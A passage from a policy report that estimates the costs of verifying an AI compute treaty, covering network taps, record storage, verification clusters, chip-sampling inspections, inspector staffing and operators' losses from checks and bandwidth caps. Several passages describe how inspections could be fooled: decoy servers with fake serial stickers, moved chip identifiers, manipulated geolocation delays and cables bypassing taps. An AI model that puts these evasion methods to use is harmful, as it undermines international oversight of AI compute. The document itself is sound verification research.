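A shortage would probably cause more delay than expense. If the optical switch doubled in price to $30,000, a tap between pods would still cost only about 0.3% of the pod. Cankaya suggests fitting boundary taps first, storage taps over the following months or year, and taps between chips once factories have expanded, which could take several years.

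### Storing the records

Storing the data behind the hashes costs far more than boundary taps do. Cankaya and colleagues consider a site with 100,000 chips that produces 200 million tokens a second. If the operator keeps every token for a year, each in a 200-byte package, it must store about 1,260 petabytes. At €500 for a 28-terabyte hard drive, the drives cost about €22.5 million. The average site in the sample regime would need €9 million (roughly $10 million) of drives, more than 50 times the price of its boundary taps.

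This estimate is close to a worst case for text, since nearly all of each package is identical from one token to the next. An operator that stored only a four-byte code for each token and rebuilt the packages when asked would need a fiftieth of the space. But the estimate leaves out the servers that hold the drives, their electricity and any backup copies. It also covers only one year, so if the agreement let inspectors challenge records from the past five years, the operator would need five times as many drives.

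Records from internal taps could be more expensive still. Storing only hashes works when the operator can reproduce the original data exactly, which is difficult for the numbers that chips exchange in training, so the tap may have to keep the sampled data itself. At 20 gigabits a second, one pod would produce about 220 terabytes of samples a day. Storing a year's worth would need about €1.4 million of drives, around an eighth of the price of the pod, while a week's worth would need about €28,000 of drives. These figures are illustrative and assume links running at full capacity. If they are roughly right, inspectors would have to check internal samples within days and then delete them, or sample much less than 0.01%.

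### Verification clusters and re-running work

No published estimate gives a price for verification clusters. Cankaya's *System Overview* recommends at least three small ones inside every data centre, all sealed off from other networks. The operator's side, the inspecting side and a third party would each trust a different cluster, and each cluster would use different hardware and software. All the clusters would process the same records, and no result would leave the room unless every cluster produced it. Cankaya thinks the whole installation might fit in three server racks.

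If each rack held 32 chips at the sample regime's $46,500 per chip, three racks would cost about $4.5 million, or 0.24% of the average site's cost. This illustrative figure excludes the secure room. The room needs tighter security than the rest of the building because the other side's equipment would be handling the operator's models and customer data there.

The jointly verified data centre proposed by Harack and colleagues would let sites share one set of clusters. If five sites did so, the hardware cost per site would fall to a fifth. But the operators would have to send their most sensitive data off site, even if encrypted, and many would probably rather pay for their own clusters.

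The clusters can be small because they re-run only a random sample of jobs. If a share *p* of all recorded jobs breaks the rules, the chance that *n* random checks find no violation is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once *n* reaches about 3/*p*. If 300 checks find nothing, inspectors can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the jobs break the rules. With 3,000 clean checks, the limit is 0.1%. These figures assume that checking a job that breaks the rules always reveals the violation.

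Inspectors need the same number of checks for a given percentage at every site, which favours large data centres, but that percentage represents more computing at a larger site. If jobs are of similar size, 0.1% of the work equals 40 chips running continuously at the average site and 700 at a site with 700,000 chips. To hold the larger site to 40 chips as well, inspectors would need about 52,500 clean checks instead of 3,000.

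Re-running ordinary requests takes little computing. At the speeds DeepSeek has reported, one eight-chip server could answer 3,000 requests of 1,000 tokens each in under four minutes. Reproducing the results exactly is slower, because AI chips round their results and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. The cluster must either use the same type of chip as the operator or imitate it in software. Cankaya argues that operators need to record little more than their software versions, how they divided the work among chips and how many requests they processed together.

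One reader of the paper objected that a single unpredictable component in the software would prevent a match, and that keeping everything reproducible would slow most real work. Cankaya replied that common programs for running models already give identical results under fixed conditions. The reader accepted this for answering requests but not for training, where each step depends on all the steps before it. Cankaya also favours starting with requests and relying on audits of finished models until inspectors can verify training. A budget for the early years should therefore treat re-running training as research, since nobody has priced it.

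### Cameras and sensors

None of these studies prices the cameras, seals, power meters or other sensors that all the taps depend on. The taps are only useful if no other cable leaves the building, so someone has to watch the doors, wiring and perimeter. Cankaya would also add sensors to detect unexpected radio signals and sound. Baker and colleagues propose measuring power use and similar signals to estimate how much computing a site has done, which would require new sensors and a way to protect them from tampering.

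Some of this equipment already exists. Data centres meter their power, and cloud companies record chip-hours and network use for billing (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). In cooperative settings, software trained on such data has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy. Ansari knows of no study of how often power readings alone would raise a false alarm, so inspectors could not yet base an accusation on those readings alone.

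An allowance can still be useful where there is no price. An allowance of $1 million per site for cameras and sensors would add about 0.05% to the cost of the average site. Even if this equipment actually cost five times as much, it would cost about the same as the price assumed for the verification clusters.

### Retrofitting against replacing the chips

A regime could instead require chips with monitoring functions built in. Baker and colleagues think this could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, because the chip would log what it computes. The extra circuitry would be cheap. In one design that Ansari describes, 10,000 small security blocks take up less than 1% of the area of a chip like the H100.

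The main expense would be replacing chips that operators already own. If those chips could not be made secure, the average site would have to replace 40,000 of them at $25,000 each. That would cost $1 billion, more than half the value of the site, compared with $25,000 to $175,000 per pod for internal taps. This comparison somewhat overstates the cost of new chips, because they would also be faster and operators replace their hardware every few years anyway. If the rule applied only to new purchases, the additional cost would be mainly the design work and the small part of each chip's area used for security.

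The cheap version would take years, however. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such functions, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. An inspectorate that waited for the chips would have little equipment in place for five and a half to eight years. No working prototype of a chip that meters its own computing for this purpose exists. Rivals would also have to trust the finished product, and Cankaya points out that arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. It therefore makes sense to retrofit existing sites and phase in secure chips later, if they prove trustworthy.

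### Cryptographic proofs

Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need for the verification clusters. They let an operator prove mathematically that a particular computation produced a particular result without revealing the data or the model, so the other side's equipment would not need access to either.

Proving every computation is currently infeasible. Using zkLLM, one A100 chip took 803 seconds to prove a single pass of a model with 13 billion parameters over 2,048 tokens. Cankaya considers a company with 200,000 chips that answers 17 billion requests a day. At 803 seconds per request, proving all of them would take about 158 million chips, nearly 800 times the company's fleet. According to a survey that Cankaya cites, special hardware should speed up proofs by a factor of 10 to 100, but even with a 100-fold speedup the company would need about eight times its fleet.

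Proving a random sample would cost much less. With 100 chips, or 0.05% of its fleet, the same company could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them succeeded, inspectors could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules. If the trend measured for zkLLM continues, each proof would take about ten times as long for a model 100 times larger. The same assurance would then require 1,000 chips, or 0.5% of the fleet, at a cost comparable to that of storage taps.

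Precision is the remaining obstacle for samples, because these proofs work with whole numbers while AI chips use rounded decimals. To match a recorded output exactly, the proof would have to reproduce the chip's rounding step by step. Nobody has yet shown how to do this efficiently, and it would add to an already high cost. Cankaya therefore treats sealed clusters as the main plan and proofs as the fallback.

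### How the prices compare with the engineers' ceilings

Engineers have set their own cost limits for this equipment. Cankaya's research note says taps should cost less than 5% as much as the computing equipment they monitor, and ideally less than 1%. The later *System Overview* allows up to 10% for the whole retrofit, with the same ideal of less than 1%. These limits are judgements about what governments and companies would accept, and no government has endorsed them. For the average site in the sample regime, 1% is $18.6 million and 10% is $186 million.

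| Equipment | Share of the site's cost | Parts for the average site |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary taps | 0.01% | $0.18 million |
| Internal taps between pods | 0.2% | $3.9 million |
| Internal taps within pods, with new transceivers | 1.5% | $27 million |
| Storage taps, suitable fibre already in place | 0.3% to 0.5% | $5.5 million to $9.4 million |
| Storage taps, with new transceivers | 0.6% to 0.8% | $12 million to $16 million |
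| Drives for one year of boundary records | 0.5% | about $10 million |
| Verification clusters (assumed price) | 0.24% | $4.5 million |
| Cameras and sensors (assumed price) | 0.05% | $1 million |

A site with boundary taps, storage taps, internal taps between pods and everything in the last three rows would spend about $25 million to $35 million, or 1.3% to 1.9% of its value. That is above the ideal but well within the ceilings. Most of the spread comes from the choice of fibre and the rules on keeping records, both of which negotiators can influence. With compact records and suitable fibre, the same site would spend 1% of its value or slightly less.

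Nobody has costed installation, spares and physical security, which could easily add as much again. Even if they tripled the bill, it would stay below 6%, a figure above the ceiling in the research note but below the one in the *System Overview*. Both ceilings cover only equipment, not any output the operator loses to technical limits.

### Research money and prototypes

Research funding so far is small compared with the price of the hardware it concerns. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists $4.1 million in recommended grants, about a third of the price of one pod. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, provided $2.7 million, the Future of Life Institute $1 million and Blake Borgeson $0.4 million. The largest grant, $1.229 million, went to the British engineering firm Amodo Design. TamperSec, which works on tamper-proof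 enclosures, was to receive $461,000. The round supported secure processors that attach to AI chips, so only part of the work applies to network taps.

In 2025, Longview Philanthropy's *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* announced a further $2 million to $10 million for designs, prototypes and attempts to break them. It also raised the possibility of spending $2 million to $10 million to start a dedicated research organisation, which would aim to produce working devices within two to three years. If both reached their upper limit, the two years' announcements would total about $24 million, near the low end of the "tens of millions" that optimists quoted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board expect development to cost. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, which reports on a workshop of about 40 people from companies, universities and other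 organisations, describes a tiny field that lacks engineers as well as funds.

The prototypes so far cover separate parts of the system. Cankaya and colleagues simulated their boundary device in Python, and it processed about 39 megabits a second. A site with 100,000 chips would need roughly 8,000 times that. The simulation overstates the gap because Python is slow, and researchers at Rice University have already reprogrammed a commercial switch to do a similar job at 100 gigabits a second. For exact re-running, Cankaya has reproduced the rounding of Qwen3 4B, a model far smaller than those a treaty would cover.

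Test results for splitters matter more to the budget than those for any other part. Amodo Design is examining whether passive splitting works at the speeds of current AI networks under realistic conditions. If it does not, the prices above for storage and internal taps would not apply, and a regime would have to begin with boundary taps alone.

A first joint test would be cheap. Cankaya and colleagues think a useful demonstration needs only one server running a model, one tap and one verification server, and they expect a small team could build the device in a few months. Two eight-chip servers would cost about $740,000 at the sample regime's prices, and five engineers paid $200,000 a year each would cost $500,000 for six months. On those assumptions, the test would cost about $1.25 million, less than a third of the grants recommended in 2024.

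## Working out how many inspectors are needed and what they cost

The number of inspectors needed depends much more on how often they are at each site than on how many chips they examine. In the sample regime, five people could examine enough chips in a year to catch a very large violation. Sending a small team to every site four times a year would take about 400 inspectors, and stationing people at every site around the clock would take about 5,000. These figures are illustrative, and some of the assumptions behind them are shaky.

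### What inspectors do at a site

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) sets out a procedure for checking exported US chips. Before the visit, the operator submits a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks, shipping records and the names of the staff who will meet the inspectors. On site, the inspectors pick chips at random, compare their serial numbers with the list and take photographs that record the time and place. Afterwards they write up any discrepancies.

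Matching serial numbers isn't enough, because people can fake them. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Prosecutors allege that the men set out non-working copies of servers for inspectors to find, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and that one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check the credentials of everyone they meet, test that the equipment works and look for tampered labels. A stronger test is to switch a chip on and verify its identity using its built-in cryptographic key, but that takes longer.

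Inspectors also have to look for chips that are not on the list. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) adapts nuclear inspectors' methods for this. Inspectors would count the chips in the server rooms, check rooms that supposedly contain none, and compare the building with its plans to find hidden rooms. Meanwhile, someone would have to watch the exits so that staff could not move chips out of a room before the inspectors reached it. A lone inspector could hardly do all this. Scher and Thiergart would also compare the site's power use with what the declared chips should draw, although they say this is difficult where a building mixes old and new chips.

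Inspectors also have to check the monitoring equipment, confirming that seals are unbroken, that cameras still have a clear view and that no cable bypasses the taps. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) adds the site's security measures and its records of large training runs to these checks.

Inspectors would also be needed when chips are moved or destroyed. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let inspectors observe every transfer of AI chips, and it would count a broken chip as working until someone certified its destruction. At one US supercomputing centre, staff replaced about 0.45% of chips a year because of faults. At that rate, the sample regime would have 90,000 faulty chips a year to destroy under supervision. If operators also replaced their whole stock every five years, they would retire another 4 million chips a year,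 and inspectors would have to supervise their destruction in bulk.

### How many chips to examine

Nobody can examine 20 million chips one by one, so inspectors would draw a random sample. Baker gives a formula for its size:

*n* = *F* × log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *M*/*N*)

- *n* is the number of chips that inspectors examine in a year.
- *N* is the number of declared chips they draw from.
- *M* is the number of chips that a serious violation would use.
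- *p* is the chance of catching the violation that the regime wants.
- *F* is the number of times a year that inspectors must repeat the exercise.

The reasoning is the same as for spot checks on recorded jobs, with *M*/*N* as the share that breaks the rules. The formula for a single round comes from setting the chance that every pick misses, (1 − *M*/*N*)ⁿ, equal to 1 − *p* and taking logarithms. When *M* is a small part of *N*, a 90% chance of detection requires checking about 2.3 × *N*/*M* chips, and a 99% chance requires twice as many.

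The formula simplifies one from Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which assumes that each chip saves a fingerprint of its memory at random moments. An inspector can catch a violation only if the chosen chip saved a fingerprint while taking part in it. If each chip saves one fingerprint every ten days on average, about 95% of the chips would save at least one within 30 days. Practically all would save one within a year, so Baker leaves this factor out.

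To test the formula on a very large stock, Baker assumed 2.5 billion chips, 125 times as many as in the sample regime. To have a 90% chance of catching a violation that used 100,000 of them for a year, inspectors would have to examine 58,000 chips a year. If the violation used 10,000, they would have to examine 580,000.

The same calculation for the sample regime, with one round a year, gives much smaller numbers for large violations. The last column uses Shavit's guess that one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year.

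| Chips used in the violation for a year | Chips to examine each year | Share of the stock | Inspectors for this task alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,600 | 0.02% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 46,000 | 0.2% | 46 |
| 100 | 460,000 | 2.3% | 460 |
| 16 | 2.9 million | 14% | 2,900 |

The first row comes to only about nine chips per site per year. But if all 10,000 chips in the violation were at one average site, they would be a quarter of its 40,000 chips, and checking nine at random would have a better than 90% chance of finding at least one of them.

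The first row also describes a very large violation. Ten thousand H100s running for a year at half their 8-bit speed could do a little over 60% of the computation that went into Grok 4. The last row corresponds to the draft treaty's limit of 16 chips, and it may overstate the inspection work needed. Sixteen chips would need two years to complete a training run large enough for the treaty to ban. If inspectors only need to catch the run by then, *F* falls to one half and the sample falls to about 1.4 million chips a year.

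An operator can't gain much by speeding up or slowing down a violation. Running 40,000 chips for three months provides the same amount of computing as running 10,000 for a year. To catch the three-month run, inspectors would need four rounds a year instead of one, but each round could check a quarter as many chips because the violating chips would be four times as common. Shavit found that stretching a run to even 100 times its length lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%.

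But faster detection requires more travel. To catch a one-month violation of the same total size, inspectors would need to draw about 380 chips every month. Those chips would be spread across about 270 of the 500 sites, so inspectors would make roughly 3,200 trips a year to examine the same 4,600 chips.

### What the formula assumes

The formula works only if inspectors choose the chips at random and the operator can't predict or influence the choice. Picking whole servers would be quicker, but an inspector would learn less from eight chips in one server than from eight in different rooms, because chips in the same server have probably all been doing the same job. Baker's version of the formula allows inspectors to pick the same chip twice. This makes little difference except for the smallest violations, where ruling out repeats would cut the sample from 2.9 million chips to about 2.7 million.

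A bigger assumption is that examining a chip always reveals whether it took part. Shavit's plan relies on chips that record their own activity and resist tampering, but no such chips are in use for this purpose. With today's chips, an inspector can confirm that a chip is present and working but needs taps and re-run jobs to find out what it did. The formula therefore works best for detecting missing chips. If an operator has sold 10,000 chips and can't produce them, a random check that picks one of them will immediately reveal that it is missing, unless the inspector accepts a fake.

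Sampling also covers only the chips on the list. Baker and colleagues treat hidden data centres as a separate problem, and the history of nuclear inspection shows why. In the 1980s the IAEA concentrated on declared plants and missed Iraq's secret weapons programme. In a 2023 study, Baker counts four states where the agency later investigated undeclared nuclear facilities. The agency learned of the sites in three of them (Syria, North Korea and Iran) mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies.

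### Visiting inspectors

The draft treaty would have states update their chip registers at least every 90 days, so it seems reasonable to plan for four visits to each site a year. The sample regime assumes that each visit takes four people five days. Visiting 500 sites four times a year would then take 40,000 inspector-days. If each inspector spends 100 days a year in the field, the regime needs 400 inspectors. Assuming each inspector costs $250,000 a year, including pay, benefits, travel, training and office costs, the total would be $100 million a year, or $5 per chip.

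The length of the visits looks reasonable by nuclear standards. An IAEA publication that Baker quotes says checking the inventory of a large plant can take up to ten inspectors 7 to 14 days, which is 70 to 140 inspector-days. The sample regime allows 80 inspector-days per site per year. Most nuclear inspections are much shorter. According to NEI Magazine, IAEA inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023 on more than 3,000 verification activities, an average of less than five days each.

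The assumption of 100 field days is harder to defend. Shavit cites 280 active IAEA inspectors in 2021. If the number was similar in 2023, each spent only about 50 days in the field. The rest of an inspector's year goes on preparation, reports, training and leave, as it would for a chip inspector. At 50 field days, the sample regime would need 800 inspectors and cost $200 million a year. A cautious budget should use this higher cost because it is based on IAEA experience rather than an assumption.

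Arms control treaties have relied on far fewer visits. Wasil and colleagues note that New START, the treaty between the United States and Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, provided for 18 on-site inspections a year. At that rate, inspectors would reach the average site in the sample regime once every 28 years. That might be tolerable for missile bases that satellites constantly monitor, but satellites can't show which chips are in a building or what those chips are doing.

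Visiting teams also need spare capacity for challenge inspections, which one party demands at short notice because it suspects a violation. Twenty of these a year, each using ten people for seven days, would take 1,400 inspector-days. That would require 14 more inspectors if each spent 100 days a year in the field, or 28 if each spent 50.

### Resident inspectors

Scher and colleagues want continuous on-site verification, which could include inspectors. For training runs above 10²² FLOP, their draft requires written approval from a US and a Chinese inspector, both physically present.

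That rule alone could give inspectors at the average site a training run to approve every three days. At half their 8-bit speed, the 20 million chips in the sample regime could perform about 6×10²⁹ operations a year. If operators used 1% of that for training runs of 10²³ FLOP each, they would start about 63,000 runs a year, or 126 at the average site. Two inspectors would have to approve each run after someone had reviewed its code and data, so it would make more sense to station inspectors at the site than to fly them in each time.

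Staffing two posts at each site around the clock, perhaps one for each rival power, would take ten people per site. A week has 168 hours, so each post needs 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about five once leave and illness are included. The whole sample regime would need 5,000 people. At $250,000 each, they would cost $1.25 billion a year, or about $62 per chip.

Permanent inspectors don't have to be on site around the clock. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees the safety of American reactors, places two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, and they get to know the site better than visitors do. The same arrangement at 500 data centres would take 1,000 people and cost $250 million a year, only slightly more than visits as frequent as the IAEA's.

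Governments could also station resident inspectors only at the largest sites. Staffing ten data centres the size of New Carlisle around the clock would take 100 people, and visiting the other 490 would take another 392. This would cost $123 million in total, less than 25% more than visits alone, and would keep 35% of the chips under permanent watch.

| Arrangement in the sample regime | Inspectors | Cost per year |
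|---|---|---|
| Four visits a year, 100 field days per inspector | 400 | $100 million |
| Residents at the ten largest sites, visits elsewhere | 492 | $123 million |
| Four visits a year, 50 field days per inspector | 800 | $200 million |
| Two residents per site in working hours | 1,000 | $250 million |
| Two posts around the clock at every site | 5,000 | $1.25 billion |

Even the most expensive arrangement is cheap compared with the hardware. With a five-year write-off, the average site costs its owner about $372 million a year, and ten resident inspectors would add $2.5 million, or 0.7%. The draft treaty requires chips to stay switched off when nobody can verify their use. If that were the only alternative, most operators would probably be glad to have the inspectors.

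Governments may object more strongly than operators, because a foreign official who spends years inside a data centre has plenty of time to learn its secrets. Under the draft treaty, sensitive sites such as military and intelligence facilities could therefore have more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors. Another precedent is the 1987 US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors watch the gates of former missile factories for thirteen years and weigh or X-ray large vehicles, but not enter the factories. Inspectors at the gates of a data centre could stop chips from leaving, but they would learn little about what the chips inside were computing.

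### Pay and training

An inspector who spends 100 days a year in the field makes 20 five-day trips. If each trip costs $4,000 in flights and hotels, travel uses $80,000 of the $250,000 allowed for each inspector, leaving $170,000 for salary, pension, insurance, training and office space. That is probably in line with what international bodies spend on experienced staff, but it is well below what leading AI companies pay experienced engineers.

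Most of the work does not require such engineers, however. Technicians can match serial numbers, check seals and test whether a server is real. Avellar and Grunewald write that people who receive chips for checking would need training to identify chips, verify serial numbers and spot tricks such as moving one chip's identifier to another. Specialists are needed to review training code or find a hidden path around a network tap. If one inspector in five were a specialist who cost $600,000 a year, the average cost per inspector would rise to $320,000. The cheapest visiting arrangement would then cost $128 million and round-the-clock residents $1.6 billion.

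Training also takes people out of the field. If inspectors stayed for five years and spent the first six months training, a tenth of all paid time would go on training. The inspectorate would have to employ about 445 inspectors to keep 400 at work, and about 5,550 to keep 5,000 at work. Recruiting 5,550 inspectors could be harder than paying for them.

### Replacing some visits

Avellar and Grunewald think on-site inspections are effective but too labour-intensive for routine use, and would reserve them for high-risk cases. Their view reflects the position of the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. The government requested $450 million for the entire agency in the 2027 fiscal year, and even the cheapest visiting arrangement in the sample regime would cost more than a fifth of that.

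One of their alternatives is to ask owners to send in randomly chosen chips. The owner would have 24 to 48 hours to ship each chip to a nearby office, such as an embassy. That deadline would be hard to meet if the chip were secretly in another country. Shavit makes a similar suggestion, partly because some operators would rather ship chips than admit inspectors. Checking 46,000 chips a year would take 46 people at Shavit's rate and cost $11.5 million, plus shipping and secure storage. The average site would send in 92 chips a year, about half as many as it would replace because of faults. But the people who receive the chips would not see the site, so they could not find hidden rooms or check the taps.

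Inspectors can also work by video, directing a member of the site's staff who walks through the building with a camera. They can ask for unexpected actions, such as opening a particular rack, to make it harder to substitute AI-generated video. Suppose video replaced two of the four yearly visits in the sample regime, and each session took two people two days, including paperwork. The 1,000 sessions would take 4,000 working days, or about 20 people. With 200 inspectors for the remaining visits, the total would be 220 people and $55 million. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of video as medium and physical inspection as high, so the saving would reduce assurance.

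The cheapest method needs hardly any inspectors. A chip can show roughly where it is by answering messages from servers at known locations, because replies take longer to arrive from farther away. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Nvidia is developing a version for its own chips. The method works only while a chip is installed and connected, and a skilled state might manipulate the delays. It would make more sense for deciding which sites to visit than for replacing visits.

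### Whether chip inspection is still comparable to nuclear inspection

Baker concluded in 2023 that the direct costs of inspecting AI chips would be "lower than or roughly similar to" those of nuclear inspection. "Roughly similar" is used loosely here, covering any cost less than ten times as large. The conclusion rests on three comparisons, one of lost output and two of inspectors' workload.

The IAEA carried out 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020. Baker compared this with estimates of 100 to 1,000 large data centres in the world, only some of which held advanced AI chips. The IAEA's figure has changed little since then, with more than 3,000 verification activities reported in 2024 at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. The sample regime would make fewer visits than that, at 2,000, and even with 1,000 sites it would make only about a third more than the IAEA. The sample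 regime would need nearly three times as many days of fieldwork as the IAEA, but this still passes Baker's test.

Baker also estimated that IAEA inspectors examine about 140,000 items a year, assuming 250 at each of 560 facilities. By comparison, the sample regime would need to check 4,600 chips to detect a violation involving 10,000. Growth in the number of chips does little to weaken this comparison. If the world's stock is now above 50 million, the sample rises to about 11,500. Baker had allowed for a stock of 2.5 billion.

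A fall in the number of chips needed for a violation is a more serious problem. If that number falls threefold each year, as mentioned earlier, work that took 10,000 chips in 2023 takes about 370 in 2026. To catch a violation of that size among 50 million chips, inspectors would have to examine about 310,000 chips a year, roughly twice the number of items the IAEA examines. After two more years at the same pace, they would have to examine 2.8 million, or 20 times the IAEA's number, even if the total number of chips stayed the same.

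Baker divides the number of items by the size of the world economy, because a world with far more chips would, on Baker's reasoning, also be rich enough to check them. Although this is a fair way to account for growth in chips, it doesn't help much with a falling threshold. Better algorithms may raise economic output but are unlikely to raise it ninefold in two years.

The comparison with the IAEA also fails if resident inspectors are at every site day and night, because that would take five thousand people, about 18 times the IAEA's 280 inspectors. Keeping two residents at each site during working hours would take fewer than four times the IAEA's number, and keeping residents at only the ten largest sites, with visits elsewhere, would take fewer than twice its number. Baker's conclusion still holds for a regime that relies mainly on visits and looks for violations involving hundreds of chips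 or more, but not for the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues if inspectors enforce its 16-chip limit by sampling. With 50 million chips in the world, they would have to examine about 7 million a year, some 50 times as many items as the IAEA examines.

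## Estimating what inspections and limits cost data centre operators

Operators would lose money in ways that an inspectorate's budget doesn't include. Chips would stand idle during checks, new sites might open late, and permanent limits could reduce what the chips earn. In the sample regime, idle time could cost as little as $12 million a year, while a lasting 1% loss of output would cost about $1.9 billion, more than stationing inspectors at every site around the clock. These figures, like all results for the sample regime, are illustrative.

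### Chips idle during checks

Baker estimated how long chips would sit idle if inspectors wanted a 90% chance of catching a violation that uses 10,000 chips for a year. By the sampling formula, they would examine 0.023% of all chips each year. Baker assumed that each examination puts 100 chips out of use for a day, so the share of output lost is 0.023% × 100 ÷ 365, or about 0.006%.

Baker compared this loss with the loss from inspecting nuclear plants. Nuclear energy sales make up 0.4% of gross world product, so if the average plant loses two days of production a year to inspections, the loss is 0.002% of world product. The estimated loss from chip inspections is three times as large only because Baker assumed, to be cautious, that AI chips produce everything in the world economy. Nuclear plants would lose about 0.55% of their own industry's output, almost 90 times the share that chip owners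 would lose. Baker warns that these estimates are extremely rough, and that the loss could be much higher if inspectors had to interrupt production at chip factories.

Operators in the sample regime write off $186 billion of equipment a year ($930 billion over five years), so losing 0.006% of output would cost them about $12 million a year. The share lost doesn't depend on how many chips exist, but it rises quickly as the violation gets smaller. Looking for violations involving 1,000 chips instead of 10,000 would cost about $120 million, and enforcing a 16-chip limit by sampling would cost $7.4 billion, or 4% of output. Inspectors could reduce these losses by examining several neighbouring chips during one stoppage, although they would learn less from each chip.

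The write-off also understates what an operator loses. In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) estimate that a 100-megawatt site with Nvidia's Blackwell chips earns nearly $200 million a month. At that rate, the average site, at 40 megawatts, would earn about $2.6 million a day, compared with a write-off of $1 million. On this basis, the $12 million becomes about $30 million. But they also assume that operators use only 70% of their chip-hours, so checks at quiet times would cost less.

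False alarms could easily cost more than scheduled checks. Cankaya's *System Overview* notes that a fingerprint may fail to match because of cheating, a random hardware error or a mistake in the checking software. It recommends that both sides agree beforehand on the stages of an investigation, ending in a finding of error or malice. If a single dispute closed the average site for twelve days, the write-off alone would equal the cost of a year's idle time from scheduled checks at all 500 sites.

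### Delay in opening a site

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the costs and revenues of a 100-megawatt site over twelve years in ten countries. In the United States, opening a year late costs about $550 million, or 5.5% of the site's roughly $10 billion value. A three-month delay costs about $178 million. Doubling the price of electricity would cost $441 million, less than the one-year delay.

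A year's delay costs an operator less than a quarter of a year's revenue at full capacity. The cost is lower than the revenue because a delay mostly postpones income, which the model discounts at about 6% a year, and because the operator can also postpone buying the chips. Chips are the most expensive part of a data centre and usually arrive at the end of construction.

A stoppage costs far more once the chips are running, because they age whether or not they are in use. Closing a 100-megawatt site for one month would lose the operator nearly $200 million, more than opening it three months late. This is a strong reason to install monitoring equipment during construction, before the chips arrive. At sites already in operation, the best time is probably when the operator replaces its chips, which happens every four years in the model.

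Scaled to the average site in the sample regime, the cost of a month's wait for an inspector's approval would be about $24 million. Closing the same site for ten days to install taps would cost $26 million in revenue. Either amount is roughly equal to the $25 million to $35 million cost of the equipment. If all the capacity that buyers added in 2025, equal to about 325 average sites, had opened a month late, operators would have lost nearly $8 billion. A regime that saved money by employing too few inspectors could therefore be very expensive for operators.

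Phillips-Robins and colleagues put more weight on the trends in their model than on any single figure. Revenue is the least certain part because it depends on a rental price of $10 an hour per chip and on guesses about how fast that price will fall. The cost of delay could also rise if operators commit to fixed delivery dates, because chips will sit in warehouses when sites are late.

### Breakdowns in the monitoring equipment

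Cankaya estimates that a broken boundary tap costs a pod $100,000 a day, assuming 50 billion tokens a day at $2 per million. That may be too high. At the speed Cankaya uses to estimate traffic, a pod would produce only 33 billion tokens a day, worth about $67,000. Scaling the Carnegie revenue figure by power gives about $17,000 a day.

Spares are worth buying even at the lowest of these values. A second set of boundary taps for the average site would cost about $177,000. It would pay for itself by preventing two days of lost output from one pod at Cankaya's figure, or ten or eleven days at the lowest value.

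### How bandwidth caps work

Strict permanent limits could cost operators much more than inspections. Koopmanschap and Barten list the levels at which four proposals would ban training runs outright: 10²⁴ operations for Scher and colleagues, 10²⁵ for Al Ramiah and colleagues, and 10²⁷ for both Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre. The run that produced Grok 4 would exceed the first two limits but not the third. Miotti and colleagues would also prohibit processing speeds above 10¹⁹ operations a second, roughly the speed of 10,000 H100s. If that cap applied to a whole building, operators would have to divide the chips at the average site in the sample regime into at least four separate clusters.

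The bandwidth cap that Scher and Thiergart suggest, a limit on data flow, is one way to enforce a training ban. Groups of chips that train a model together exchange far more data than groups that answer users' questions, so a low enough cap should block large training runs while barely affecting ordinary use.

In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) proposed a cap of 1 megabyte a second between two servers with two A100 chips each, and measured the traffic that different kinds of work produced.

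| Work | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 to 3 gigabytes a second |
| Training with DiLoCo, which synchronises the servers only occasionally | Bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes a second, with almost nothing in between |
| Loading a model | Briefly above the cap |
| Generating images | Peaks of 700 kilobytes a second |
| Answering in text | About 10 kilobytes a second |

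Video generation produced less traffic than image generation because the chips spent longer computing between transfers. An alarm set at 1 megabyte a second would have detected both kinds of training, and the permitted services would have triggered it only during initial loading.

Blocking training is harder than detecting it. The ordinary training run sent more than 10 terabytes between the servers, which would take almost four months under the cap instead of about an hour and a half. DiLoCo reduced the total to about 100 gigabytes, which would take 28 hours, so by this rough calculation the cap would slow the DiLoCo run only about twentyfold.

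Larger models should be harder to train this way, because a single group of chips can't hold a full copy. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes capping each pod (here, a rack of 72 chips) at 1 gigabit a second. The company, which is developing such a system, estimates that training a model ten times the size of today's largest would take at least 350 times as long. That figure comes from an appendix that an AI system wrote, and nobody has built or tested the design.

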